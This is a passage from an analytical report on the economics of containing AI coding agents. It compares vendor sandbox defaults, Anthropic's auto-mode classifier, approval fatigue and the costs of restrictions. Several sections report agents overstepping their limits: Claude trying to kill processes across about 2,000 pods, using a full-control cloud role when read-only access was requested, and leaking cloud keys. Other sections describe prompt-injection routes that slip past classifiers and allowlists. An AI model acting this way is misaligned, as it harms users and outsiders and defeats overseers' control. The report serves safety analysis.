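Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a related problem they call interdependent security. An airline that screens its own passengers' luggage is still exposed to bags transferred from an airline that doesn't. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that two companies exchange data through their agents, and that containment costs each company 10. It averts 12 of the company's own losses if the other company also contains its agents, but only 8 if it doesn't, because trouble can still arrive from the other company. Neither gains by adopting containment alone, so the companies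 can get stuck without it even though both would prefer to have it. A rule that got both to adopt it would need little enforcement afterwards, because neither would gain by stopping.

Interdependence can also have the opposite effect, where one person's precautions make others less careful. For example, a parent may skip a child's vaccination because other children's vaccinations already protect the child. A mandate in that situation needs continuing enforcement.

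### How much would a self-interested firm spend?

So far containment has been either on or off. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a model in 2002 for the more general question of how much a firm should spend on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* sets out its terms. The firm's vulnerability *v* is the probability of a breach under current conditions, and *L* is the loss if a breach happens, so the expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the probability of a breach to *S(z, v)*. The firm chooses *z* to maximize its net benefit:

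(*v* − *S(z, v)*) × *L* − *z*

A firm should keep spending on security until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb examined two broad families of functions that describe how spending reduces the probability of a breach, both with diminishing returns. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. The best amount also doesn't always rise with vulnerability. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), a firm may get a better return from protecting moderately vulnerable information than from protecting the most vulnerable.

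The rule covers only what a firm should spend to protect itself, so it leaves out losses to third parties. Suppose the total expected loss is 100, and spending *z* reduces it to 100/(1 + 0.1*z*), a function from one of Gordon and Loeb's families. A firm that bore the whole loss would spend about 22, leaving an expected loss of about 32. A firm that bears only 40% of the loss, the user's share in the worked example, spends 10 and leaves an expected loss of 50. The combined cost of precautions and losses rises from about 53 to 60. The firm's spending would still be well within the 37% bound, so checking it against the bound wouldn't reveal that the firm spends too little.

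The bound is also less general than is sometimes suggested. Colorado State University's *Gordon-Loeb Models*, a set of course slides, notes that the model was worked out from economic concepts without any data, although the Smith School says that later tests at least partly confirmed it. The bound also assumes that protection improves smoothly as spending rises, whereas a sandbox is closer to all or nothing. If the expected loss is 15 and a sandbox costing 10 removes all of it, the sandbox is worth buying even though it costs 67% of the expected loss.

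### Two models of the AI market

The older arguments concern software in general. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the AI supply chain and reaches a more mixed answer. In the model, one upstream provider trains an AI model and charges several competing downstream firms to use it. The AI lowers the firms' production costs but causes accidents, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice, which cost the firms money through lost reputation or fines. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over fees. The firms then add their own safety training and compete for customers.

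Tsoy finds that downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, but it doesn't take their lost sales into account when deciding how much to invest. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a cost reduction is worth 2.3 times as much to the firm that achieves it as to the whole industry.

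Firms can invest more than the industry would like and still invest too little. Tsoy also compares the firms' investment with the level that maximizes "market welfare", which is industry profit plus consumers' benefits from the product. If the provider's investment is held fixed, the five firms invest slightly less than that level, while ten such firms would invest more. Market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, the best level of investment can rise or fall, because producing less also means fewer accidents.

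The provider is more likely to invest too little. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI, but it recovers only part of that value in fees. The firms would together pay for more safety, but each negotiates separately. Minimum safety standards, whether for the provider or for the firms, never lower total safety in this model and raise it if they are set high enough. Strict standards also cut profits and may lead firms to stop using the AI or the provider to leave the market. Tsoy contrasts this with a 2025 model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari in which weak regulation can reduce safety.

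Tsoy's analysis of liability is relevant to the rule that made the vendor pay half. If the law divides existing liability differently between provider and firms, only the fees change, because the provider passes its share on to the firms. New liability, for harm that nobody in the chain was paying for before, gives both sides more reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers profits and so leaves less money for that investment. The stronger incentive outweighs the lost profit if investment can prevent most of the accidents.

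Tsoy's model has limited bearing on containment because of its assumptions. It leaves out catastrophic risks, treats the firms as identical, and assumes that enforcement is perfect and that AI doesn't let one firm drive out the others. Two other assumptions matter more here. The first is that the downstream firm loses something from every accident, which leaves out harm to strangers who never complain. The second is that firms invest in safety by training on more data, which never makes the AI less useful, whereas containment is unpopular because it does. The model is therefore a reason to expect competition to reduce embarrassing errors, but it doesn't contradict the worked example.

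Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that the cost of having an AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the work falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and expertise. In their account, AI was first widely adopted where people could check the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. As agents take on longer tasks, more of the work becomes cheap to do but too expensive to check. Competition then makes it "privately rational" to deploy agents without checking, because the firm keeps the gains while others share the risk. They call this the "Trojan Horse" externality. They add that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two may have the same blind spots.

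This theory fits the approval fatigue that Anthropic observed, but it concerns the direction of incentives and includes no estimate of how large the harm is. The externality it describes is also broader than the one at issue here, because it includes work that scores well on some measure but misses what people wanted. Containment can't detect a misleading report or a badly designed product, but it can limit the damage an unchecked agent is able to do, which makes it a partial substitute for checking each action. Catalini and colleagues propose liability that makes firms pay for rare, severe losses, along with public investment in ways of checking AI's work, but they don't propose a rule about defaults.

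### When would a remedy be worth its cost?

An externality doesn't justify every remedy. Coase pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms the other, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. If containment cost 16 a year in the worked example, it would not be worth using to avert 15 of harm, even though strangers would lose 9 without it.

Someone else may also be able to prevent the harm more cheaply. In a case Dourado describes, networks of hijacked computers flooded a Georgian newspaper's website with traffic in 2008. The newspaper moved to Google's blogging service, which could absorb the flood, and this was far cheaper than securing thousands of strangers' computers. If third parties in the example could protect themselves completely for 2, the total cost without containment would be 8, including the user's expected harm of 6. Containment costs 10, so requiring it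 would make things worse. Third parties should protect themselves instead whenever they can do so for less than 4.

Potential victims can realistically protect themselves against some harms from agents. A website can limit automated bookings, and a software project can require a human to review submitted code. But each potential victim has to pay for its own defences against every agent, while a vendor can write a default once for all its users. Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff, failed to keep the agents out. The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost will probably differ by type of harm, which counts against a rule that treats all agents alike.

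Dourado also asks advocates of regulation to name the worthwhile precautions that firms are failing to take, and found few specific examples in the debate over infrastructure security. That challenge is easier to meet for agents, since Claude Code had a working sandbox that was off by default. But we lack evidence that turning it on would prevent enough harm to outweigh the inconvenience, so a mandate could require too much protection. Dourado adds that compliance costs burden small companies and start-ups most.

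Lowering the cost of containment may achieve as much as a penalty. Hahn and Layne-Farrar argue that automatic updates make security fixes easier to install, which should lead people to install more of them even if they care no more about security than before. In the example, the user would buy a better sandbox voluntarily if it cost 5 instead of 10, because the user's own expected harm is 6.

Containment also costs some users more than others, which affects how hard a rule should make it to switch off. Suppose some users lose 10 a year to containment, and others lose 22 because it constantly interrupts their work. In both cases it averts losses of 15, of which the user would bear only 6. The first group should therefore keep containment and the second should not, but both gain by switching it off, the first by 4 and the second by 16. If switching it off takes effort worth 5, only the second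 group will do it, which is the right outcome for both. If it takes one click, nearly everyone will switch it off. If it can't be switched off, the second group loses 22 a year to avert losses of 15.

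## What do agent vendors ship today, and what moves them?

If vendors build what buyers will pay for, and buyers ignore losses to third parties, we would expect agents to ship with little containment. Coding agents are the easiest to check, because several companies sell close substitutes and publish their settings in detail. In October 2026, two of four widely used coding agents ran commands in a sandbox by default, and the other two shipped with the sandbox turned off.

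### The defaults

The four products are OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared their documentation on 8 October. The table combines that comparison with what OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub (2026) publish about their own products.

| | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
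|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the information | June and October 2026 | October 2026 | December 2026 | September and October 2026 |
| Does it include a sandbox? | Yes | Yes, on Windows only through a Linux layer | Yes, on Windows only through a Linux layer | Yes |
| Is the sandbox on at first use? | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode | No | No |
| What can sandboxed commands reach on the network? | Nothing | Common sources of software packages | No site is approved in advance | Depends on the user's or employer's settings |
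| Can sandboxed commands read credentials? | The default limits restrict writing, not reading | Reading outside the project needs no approval | Yes, including login keys and cloud credentials | Settings control access to GitHub credentials and can block folders |
| What if the sandbox cannot start? | Users must choose full access themselves, which suggests it fails closed | A classifier decides on commands that can't run inside it | Commands run without it, unless someone changes a setting | The command fails with an error |
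| Who can turn it off? | The user, unless an administrator forbids it | The user, by choosing another mode | The user, unless an administrator locks it | The user, unless an employer requires it |

On a Mac, all four products use Seatbelt, a sandbox that Apple builds into the operating system. On Linux, they all draw on the same few standard tools, so technology doesn't explain the split. Anthropic and GitHub have working sandboxes and have chosen to leave them off.

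Having the sandbox on also gives only partial protection, because in all four products part of the agent runs outside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder, Claude's file-reading tool can still read it, and the list of allowed websites doesn't restrict Claude's web-fetching tool. Local MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to other tools and services, run with the user's full access. Copilot puts those servers inside its sandbox by default, according to Cornelißen, while Claude Code and Cursor do not. So a Copilot user who turns the sandbox on gets wider coverage in this respect than a Cursor user, whose sandbox is on by default. On Windows, though, Copilot's network limit works only if programs respect the computer's proxy settings, a design OpenAI called "advisory" and replaced in Codex.

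Claude Code relies mainly on its network limit to protect credentials. A sandboxed command can read the user's cloud keys and inherits any secrets in Claude Code's environment, but the limit leaves it nowhere to send them. The cloud version of Codex handles secrets more safely. OpenAI makes them available during setup and removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't leak them even if an attacker takes control of it.

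The defaults also differ in how a user loosens them. A Codex user who turns on network access gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on a separate filter. Another Codex option, which OpenAI nicknames "yolo" and advises against, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Claude Code's sandbox, once on, lets the user allow websites one at a time. Codex starts out stricter, but an annoyed user can lose most of the protection in one step.

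Other agents vary even more. The first version of Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine that nobody could switch off. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had its sandbox off by default but turned it on automatically when the user chose to skip all approvals, according to Google's 2025 documentation. That is the reverse of the Codex option, and it adds protection when nobody is checking the agent's actions. OpenClaw's documentation in early 2026 described sandboxing as optional, and in the owner's sessions the agent's tools ran directly on the owner's machine. When OpenAI runs long-lived agents like OpenClaw internally, it adds Codex's sandbox, automatic review of actions and a separate identity for the agent.

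### Auto mode in Claude Code

Until August 2026, Claude Code relied mainly on approval prompts. The agent had to ask before every file write and shell command, a default that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called deliberately conservative. On 14 August, Anthropic replaced the prompts with auto mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and API users had to opt in at first, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month.

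In auto mode, a classifier examines each proposed action and blocks it if it looks harmful or doesn't match what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes several additions. A separate detector scans web pages, files and tool results for hidden instructions, and adds a warning to the prompt if it finds any. When a command could discard unsaved work, the classifier is told whether there is any. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To take one of those actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

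Unlike a sandbox, the classifier has to recognize a harmful action before it can stop it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes an attack it might miss. The instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some model files with a particular tool and then run the tests. This looks like ordinary setup, but the tool is malicious and sends out all the data it can reach. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against that. A sandbox with a strict allowlist would let the tool run but block its connection to the attacker's address, without having to recognize the tool as malicious.

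A classifier can also stop some harmful actions that a sandbox probably can't. Anthropic reports that Claude, in a long session inside the company, tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and to delete jobs that were using hundreds of graphics processors. On another occasion, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode stopped both. Tighter permissions on the accounts would also have stopped them, but a sandbox on the employee's computer might not have stopped either, since the agent was using access that its work seemed to require.

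Anthropic's main reason for the change was that people review commands badly. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts they saw. Willison summarizes an experiment Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

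About 86% of the dangerous commands got past the testers, nearly eight times the 11% that would have got past auto mode. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but the gap is wide enough that auto mode is very likely better than prompts at catching a given dangerous command. Total harm is harder to predict. If people responded to auto mode by giving agents eight times as much similar work, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. An increase that large is possible, because auto mode exists partly so that agents can work unattended. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

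The company's other evidence concerns prompt injection. Anthropic hired a firm called Trajectory Labs to test 72 attack scenarios, each repeated ten times, on agents using a browser connection that the firm had built:

| Agent and mode | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
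| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

These results are impressive, but they are weak evidence about auto mode itself. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The low rate is mainly due to the models' training, and Anthropic itself says the results should be read as a measurement of the underlying model. The comparison with Codex is also limited because Trajectory Labs left out the safeguards that both companies build into their own browser products, and OpenAI updated its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attacks also went through browser tools, which a sandbox around shell commands doesn't cover, so the results can't show whether Codex's sandbox or Claude Code's classifier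 protects users better.

Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but objects that 11% of dangerous actions would still get through, and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. In November, Willison released three prototypes that do this for Claude Code, Codex and Pi (*External sandboxes for coding agents*, 2026). Every command runs in a separate Linux environment that can reach only the folders and sites the user has allowed. The prototypes help only people who already worry about containment enough to look for it.

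Vonk, a consultant who had chosen auto mode months earlier, is concerned that people who switched it on knew what it did and accepted the risk, but a default also applies to people who have never thought about it. Vonk would still configure the mode by hand. Anthropic seems to have considered some of this, since it did not change any default that a user or administrator had pinned, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

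None of this explains why the sandbox is off, since a user can run it together with the classifier. Anthropic's published comparisons are with human reviewers, unguarded models and a rival's product. They support replacing the prompts, but don't show how much protection Claude Code's own sandbox would add or how much work it would disrupt.

### Why the defaults differ

Vendors respond partly to how quickly users lose patience with approval requests. Before April 2026, Codex users had to choose between a default mode that often asked for approval and a full-access mode that never did. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) presents OpenAI's automatic review as an alternative to both. A second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, while actions inside the sandbox proceed without review. If the reviewing agent crashes or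 times out, the requested action doesn't run.

Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore responding to the same complaint, but OpenAI already had a sandbox to determine which actions needed review. Anthropic uses a classifier that judges actions whether or not they run in a sandbox. Anthropic may also expect a sandbox to annoy its users. In its documentation, the company promises to show readers how to turn the sandbox on and "fix what it breaks".

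Annoying safeguards can push users toward less protection than the vendor intended. Anthropic says that repeated prompts at Gusto, a payroll software company, had been driving engineers toward skipping permission checks altogether. A vendor that expects this might reasonably ship a milder safeguard so that users don't turn it off. This argument applies to sandboxes only if they annoy users about as much as prompts do, and they may not. Claude Code has a setting that lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt, so a sandbox could reduce the number of prompts.

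Vendors also compete over how long an agent can work alone. Vorwerck advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default, and GitHub lists "more autonomous agent workflows" among the benefits of sandboxing. This competition can increase containment, because customers are more willing to leave a contained agent unattended. It also gives vendors a reason to prefer safeguards that rarely stop the work. A classifier that interrupts only when an action looks suspicious is easier to sell than a sandbox that blocks an unfamiliar website even when the request is harmless.

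Support from the operating system matters mostly on Windows. OpenAI's *Sandboxing*, an older page, called Codex's Windows sandbox experimental and recommended running Codex through Linux or a Docker container (an isolated environment for software) instead. By November 2026, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described a sandbox that worked across macOS, Linux and Windows. Claude Code still runs commands unsandboxed on Windows unless the user installs a Linux layer. Microsoft has made this easier to fix by releasing a free, open-source component that translates one set of rules into each operating system's built-in controls. Microsoft developed it for agents with and without a person present, according to *Bringing local models and sandboxed tools to Windows and GitHub Copilot* (Nikoletich and Schaefer, 2026).

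But Copilot uses that component and still leaves its sandbox off by default, so better tools don't automatically lead to stricter defaults. A vendor without a native Windows sandbox can still turn sandboxing on for other platforms. Cursor has none for Windows, yet it turns its sandbox on in its recommended mode.

### Enterprise buyers and insurers

Vendors seem to have built some of these controls mainly for large customers. When GitHub released Copilot's sandbox as a preview in June 2026, it said developers and enterprises needed stronger guarantees as Copilot took more actions. In the finished version, an employer can require the sandbox and set rules that its developers can't weaken. Anthropic lets administrators fix the starting mode for a whole organization or disable auto mode, and it gave Enterprise customers extra time to review the new default before it reached them.

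At Nuro, according to Vorwerck, engineers hated approving prompts, but security and legal risks made skipping the checks too dangerous. One engineer had started building an equivalent of auto mode before Anthropic released it. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and one of its managers configured it not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so they may not be typical, but they show that some buyers ask for limits.

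Enterprise demand explains defaults less well. A company with a security team needs a sandbox it can turn on and lock, and has little reason to care how the product behaves for a freelancer. Copilot fits this pattern well, because an employer can impose strict limits on every developer while an individual subscriber starts with none. An employer's rules also mainly protect the employer. They protect outsiders when they block a connection that would have been an attack on someone else, but a company that writes its own rules will allow whatever its work needs.

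Insurers could represent some of the outsiders, since they pay when a policyholder is liable for harm to someone else. So far they have mostly backed away from covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions then. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI.

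An insurance exclusion leaves the deployer to pay for its agent's damage, so a careful deployer should want more containment. That depends on the deployer noticing the exclusion and being held liable in court. If the deployer then can't afford to pay, the victim ends up worse off than if the deployer had been insured. Insurers could affect defaults more directly by making a sandbox a condition of coverage, as cyber insurers already often do with a second login step besides a password. Public examples of a sandbox condition are hard to find, however, and a hobbyist is unlikely to have a relevant policy.

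### Market failure or honest disagreement?

The case for leaving vendors alone is stronger than the theory of underprovision might suggest. All four coding agents acquired a sandbox without a law requiring one, and GitHub includes Copilot's at no extra charge. Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on the affected plans for its classifier's extra computing. It also published a comparison of its resistance to attack with a rival's, as a vendor might if customers chose products partly on safety. Codex shows that a popular agent can ship with network access off. The externality may not matter much to whether vendors ship a sandbox, because a sandbox protects the user's own files and keys well enough to be worth having.

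However, a customer who accepts the defaults gets a sandbox from OpenAI but not from GitHub, though the products do much the same job. Few buyers will know this when they choose. If having the sandbox on barely inconveniences users, GitHub and Anthropic are passing up easy protection. If it inconveniences them a lot, it is odd that OpenAI and Cursor keep it on by default when their rivals don't. At least one group of vendors has probably misjudged its customers, unless those customers differ more than they appear to.

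How vendors treat their own staff is useful evidence of what they think works, because a vendor bears much of the damage on its own computers. According to OpenAI (2026), its employees must run Codex inside the sandbox and can't choose full access. The company allows connections to expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own staff, and one of its employees told Willison that almost everyone there uses it. Since each company relies internally on roughly the kind of protection it sells, the two seem to disagree sincerely about what works. It is hard to believe that Anthropic considers auto mode inadequate and ships it only because customers bear the risk.

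However, this evidence concerns harm to the user. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test could harm the user through stolen data, fraud or phishing. The three cases that Anthropic said auto mode had stopped internally threatened Anthropic's own data, computing and accounts. A company running an agent internally can ignore outsiders' losses just as its customers can. Vendors may be honestly weighing users' losses against users' convenience and still not count outsiders' losses.

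A vendor could test whether users misjudge the sandbox by switching it on for a random half of its new customers and recording how many turn it off, how much work they finish and how often they lose data. If most people kept it on and worked as fast as the other half, the burden on users would be a poor reason to leave it off by default. If many turned it off after it blocked legitimate work, GitHub and Anthropic would have a good case for leaving it off. Vendors probably have some of this information already. GitHub can compare employers that require the sandbox with those that don't, although employers careful enough to require it may differ in other ways too.

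Detecting the externality would take different evidence, starting with a count of harmful sessions, with and without a sandbox, that separates users' losses from everyone else's. It would also help to see how a vendor responds when it has to pay for other people's losses. If it tightened its defaults even though the sandbox was no cheaper or less annoying than before, that would be good evidence that it had previously ignored those losses. If it kept its defaults and paid the claims, it more likely considers the sandbox not worth the expense and annoyance.

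## What does containment prevent, and what does it cost?

Whether a sandbox is worth its expense and annoyance depends on the harm. It can stop an agent from deleting a user's photo folder, but not from sending an embarrassing email through an account the user connected. The table lists five kinds of harm and the limits that help most with each.

| Harm | Limits that help most | Who bears most of the loss | What can still go wrong |
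|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental deletion | A file sandbox; for databases and online accounts, read-only access | The user or deployer | The agent can delete files in its own project folder |
| Stolen credentials | Keeping keys where the agent can't read them; egress control | The user at first, then anyone whose data the keys unlock | The agent can misuse a key that its task requires |
| Leaked data | Egress control; limits on what the agent can read | The user and the people the data describes | Data can leave through a permitted site or a connected account |
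| Attacks on outside systems | Egress control; narrow account permissions | Third parties | The agent can attack a site it has permission to visit |
| Unwanted purchases or messages | Spending caps; lists of approved recipients | The user for purchases; recipients and people mentioned for messages | Purchases under the cap and messages to approved recipients still go through |

### Who each limit protects

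File sandboxes mostly protect the user. They keep an agent from damaging files outside its project, which the user already has good reason to want. But they don't prevent all of the user's losses. The agents that deleted Jason Lemkin's database and Summer Yue's emails were using access they had been given for their tasks, so a file sandbox would not have prevented either deletion. Tighter permissions on the database and the email account would have.

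A file sandbox protects outsiders only indirectly, by helping to keep egress control working. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that an agent without file limits could easily escape its sandbox and get network access. The direct protection comes from egress control and narrow account permissions, which stop an agent from attacking a stranger's server or passing on a stranger's data.

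Limits on an agent's network access, emails and payments are harder to set in advance than a file sandbox. Setting up a file sandbox takes little more than the name of the folder the user is working in, whereas an egress control requires a list of every site the agent will need. For coding, that list is fairly predictable because most projects download software from the same few sources. But an agent that compares flight prices has to visit sites nobody thought to list, and an email agent often has to write to strangers. The vendor can't know which recipients or payment amounts are normal for a particular user. A law that required only a file sandbox would make vendors supply the protection that users have most reason to demand anyway, and it would do little for third parties.

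Even a short allowlist leaves gaps, because permitting an address permits everything an agent can do there. Anthropic describes a case in which hidden instructions led Claude Cowork to send a user's files to an attacker through Anthropic's own service. The egress control allowed the transfer, as designed, because the product can't work without that address. Anthropic now checks whose account the traffic belongs to as well as where it is going. Anthropic also received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. Limiting the agent's commands doesn't prevent harm that happens before the agent starts work.

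Narrow account permissions may become easier to set. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies give employees access by job role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions it needs each time and withhold the rest. The agent can't leak a credential it never receives, however capable it is. This should work well for a request like "summarize yesterday's sales". A request like "sort out the billing problem" doesn't specify which accounts the agent will need, so the software might grant more access than is safe or not enough to do the task.

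### How well people review an agent's actions

When a vendor can't set a limit in advance, it usually asks the user instead, and people rarely refuse. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's approval rate rose from about 93% in May 2026 to 97% in August. This doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful, since the mix of users and commands may have changed.

In the August report, Anthropic found that users rejected only 3% of requests to take a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than individual commands, but the gap also suggests that people object when requests are infrequent and worth reading.

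Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, also measured approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may not be fatigue, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers missed about five dangerous commands in six. Most of these testers either didn't read the command or didn't recognize the danger.

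Approval rates also don't measure how often users interrupt an agent. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. A user who approves every prompt may still supervise reasonably well by watching the agent's overall direction and stepping in when it looks wrong. This fails when the user isn't watching, and it is too slow to stop a harmful command that takes a second to run.

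Many users have largely stopped relying on permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, so the alternative to containment in those sessions was no review.

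### What classifiers catch

The finding that Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions comes from a small test. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company collected 52 real cases from its employees' sessions in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the result is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. The test also includes only actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

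In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A sandbox works without interpreting consent, but it can't protect the history if it is on a server that the agent has permission to change.

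The classifier was better at catching data leaks, missing 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff. That low rate matters because when an action is wrongly blocked, the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Serious harm, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but people who chose that mode may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

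An outside stress test found a gap in what the classifier checks. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* (besthub.dev) reports that researchers gave agents tasks that left their permissions unclear. When the expected command-line tool was missing, the agents often edited files directly. Of the actions that changed something, 93 (36.8%) never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without a check. A typical file sandbox also allows those edits, so it would not close this gap.

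The strongest evidence for limits outside the model is still Anthropic's internal exercise, in which Claude leaked an employee's cloud keys in 24 of 25 runs. But all 25 runs used the same prompt, so they show that this attack worked reliably, not that 96% of such attacks would. Auto mode's rule against sending secrets out might now stop the same prompt, if the classifier detected what the command was doing.

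### What sandboxes have measurably improved

The published benefits of sandboxes mostly concern convenience. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside the boundary can run without asking. Cursor, which described its sandbox in February 2026, reports that sandboxed agents stop about 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. An agent can stop for reasons other than a permission prompt, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's sandbox works better. Neither company has published enough detail to rule out that these reductions arise partly because people who use the sandbox do different work.

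Fewer prompts might also improve safety a little. If 100 prompts became 16, a user would see most of them while still fairly fresh. In the tester experiment, fresher testers caught 17% of dangerous commands, compared with 5% for those who were less fresh.

We have no direct measurement of how much harm a sandbox prevents in ordinary use, whereas classifiers at least have a catch rate. A sandbox reliably blocks whatever falls outside its boundary, but nobody has published how many harmful actions by customers' agents would have crossed it.

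### How much restrictions reduce an agent's success

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues tested the drawbacks more carefully in *Permission Denied* (2026). They ran 12 combinations of model and harness on the same 89 command-line tasks from a standard benchmark, three times at each of three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent had full administrator powers, free network access and a writable disk. The middle level removed only the administrator powers. The strictest level also limited the network to an allowlist of 205 domains, made most of the disk read-only and prevented the agent from regaining any privileges.

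In all 12 combinations, the strictest policy lowered the success rate by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost but an 18-point drop in success rate.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it forbade. The results for the other 82, averaged over all the agents, are more useful for judging a default:

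| Outcome | Open | No administrator powers | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing the agents' administrator powers accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. A coding agent on a laptop usually runs as an ordinary user, without those powers, so switching on its sandbox wouldn't cause that part of the loss. The network, disk and privilege restrictions together account for the other 1.8 points. This separates the effects only roughly, but it suggests that the headline losses overstate what most programmers would lose with a default sandbox.

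The losses were also concentrated in particular tasks. For 50 of the 82, the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, and the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. The other 32 tasks needed a different approach, and on these the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% and the average cost was 2.6 times as high. The sandbox might be barely noticeable to a programmer who mostly edits existing code but could infuriate one who constantly installs unfamiliar software.

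Davidovich and colleagues ran two of the tasks 100 times each at the open and strictest levels to find the source of the extra cost. The median cost roughly tripled at the strictest level for both tasks, while the success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from its source code when the agent couldn't download it. The agents had no warning of the restrictions and nobody to ask for an exception. An agent should waste less effort if the product tells it what is off-limits and lets the user approve a site.

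At the study's strictest level, the network limit, which does the most to protect third parties, was also the restriction that most often got in the agents' way. Among runs with complete records, 500 hit the network limit, 283 hit a limit on privileges and 158 hit a file limit. Only one of the 89 tasks failed solely because of the network limit, but it often forced agents to find a less direct way to do a task.

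Earlier studies reached mixed results. Davidovich and colleagues cite two systems for enforcing security rules. CaMeL lowered the agent's success rate by several points and required 2.8 times as much text processing, while Progent preserved most of the agent's usefulness. All of these studies measure the drawbacks of restrictions, but *Permission Denied* doesn't measure how much its policies improved security.

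### Other costs to users

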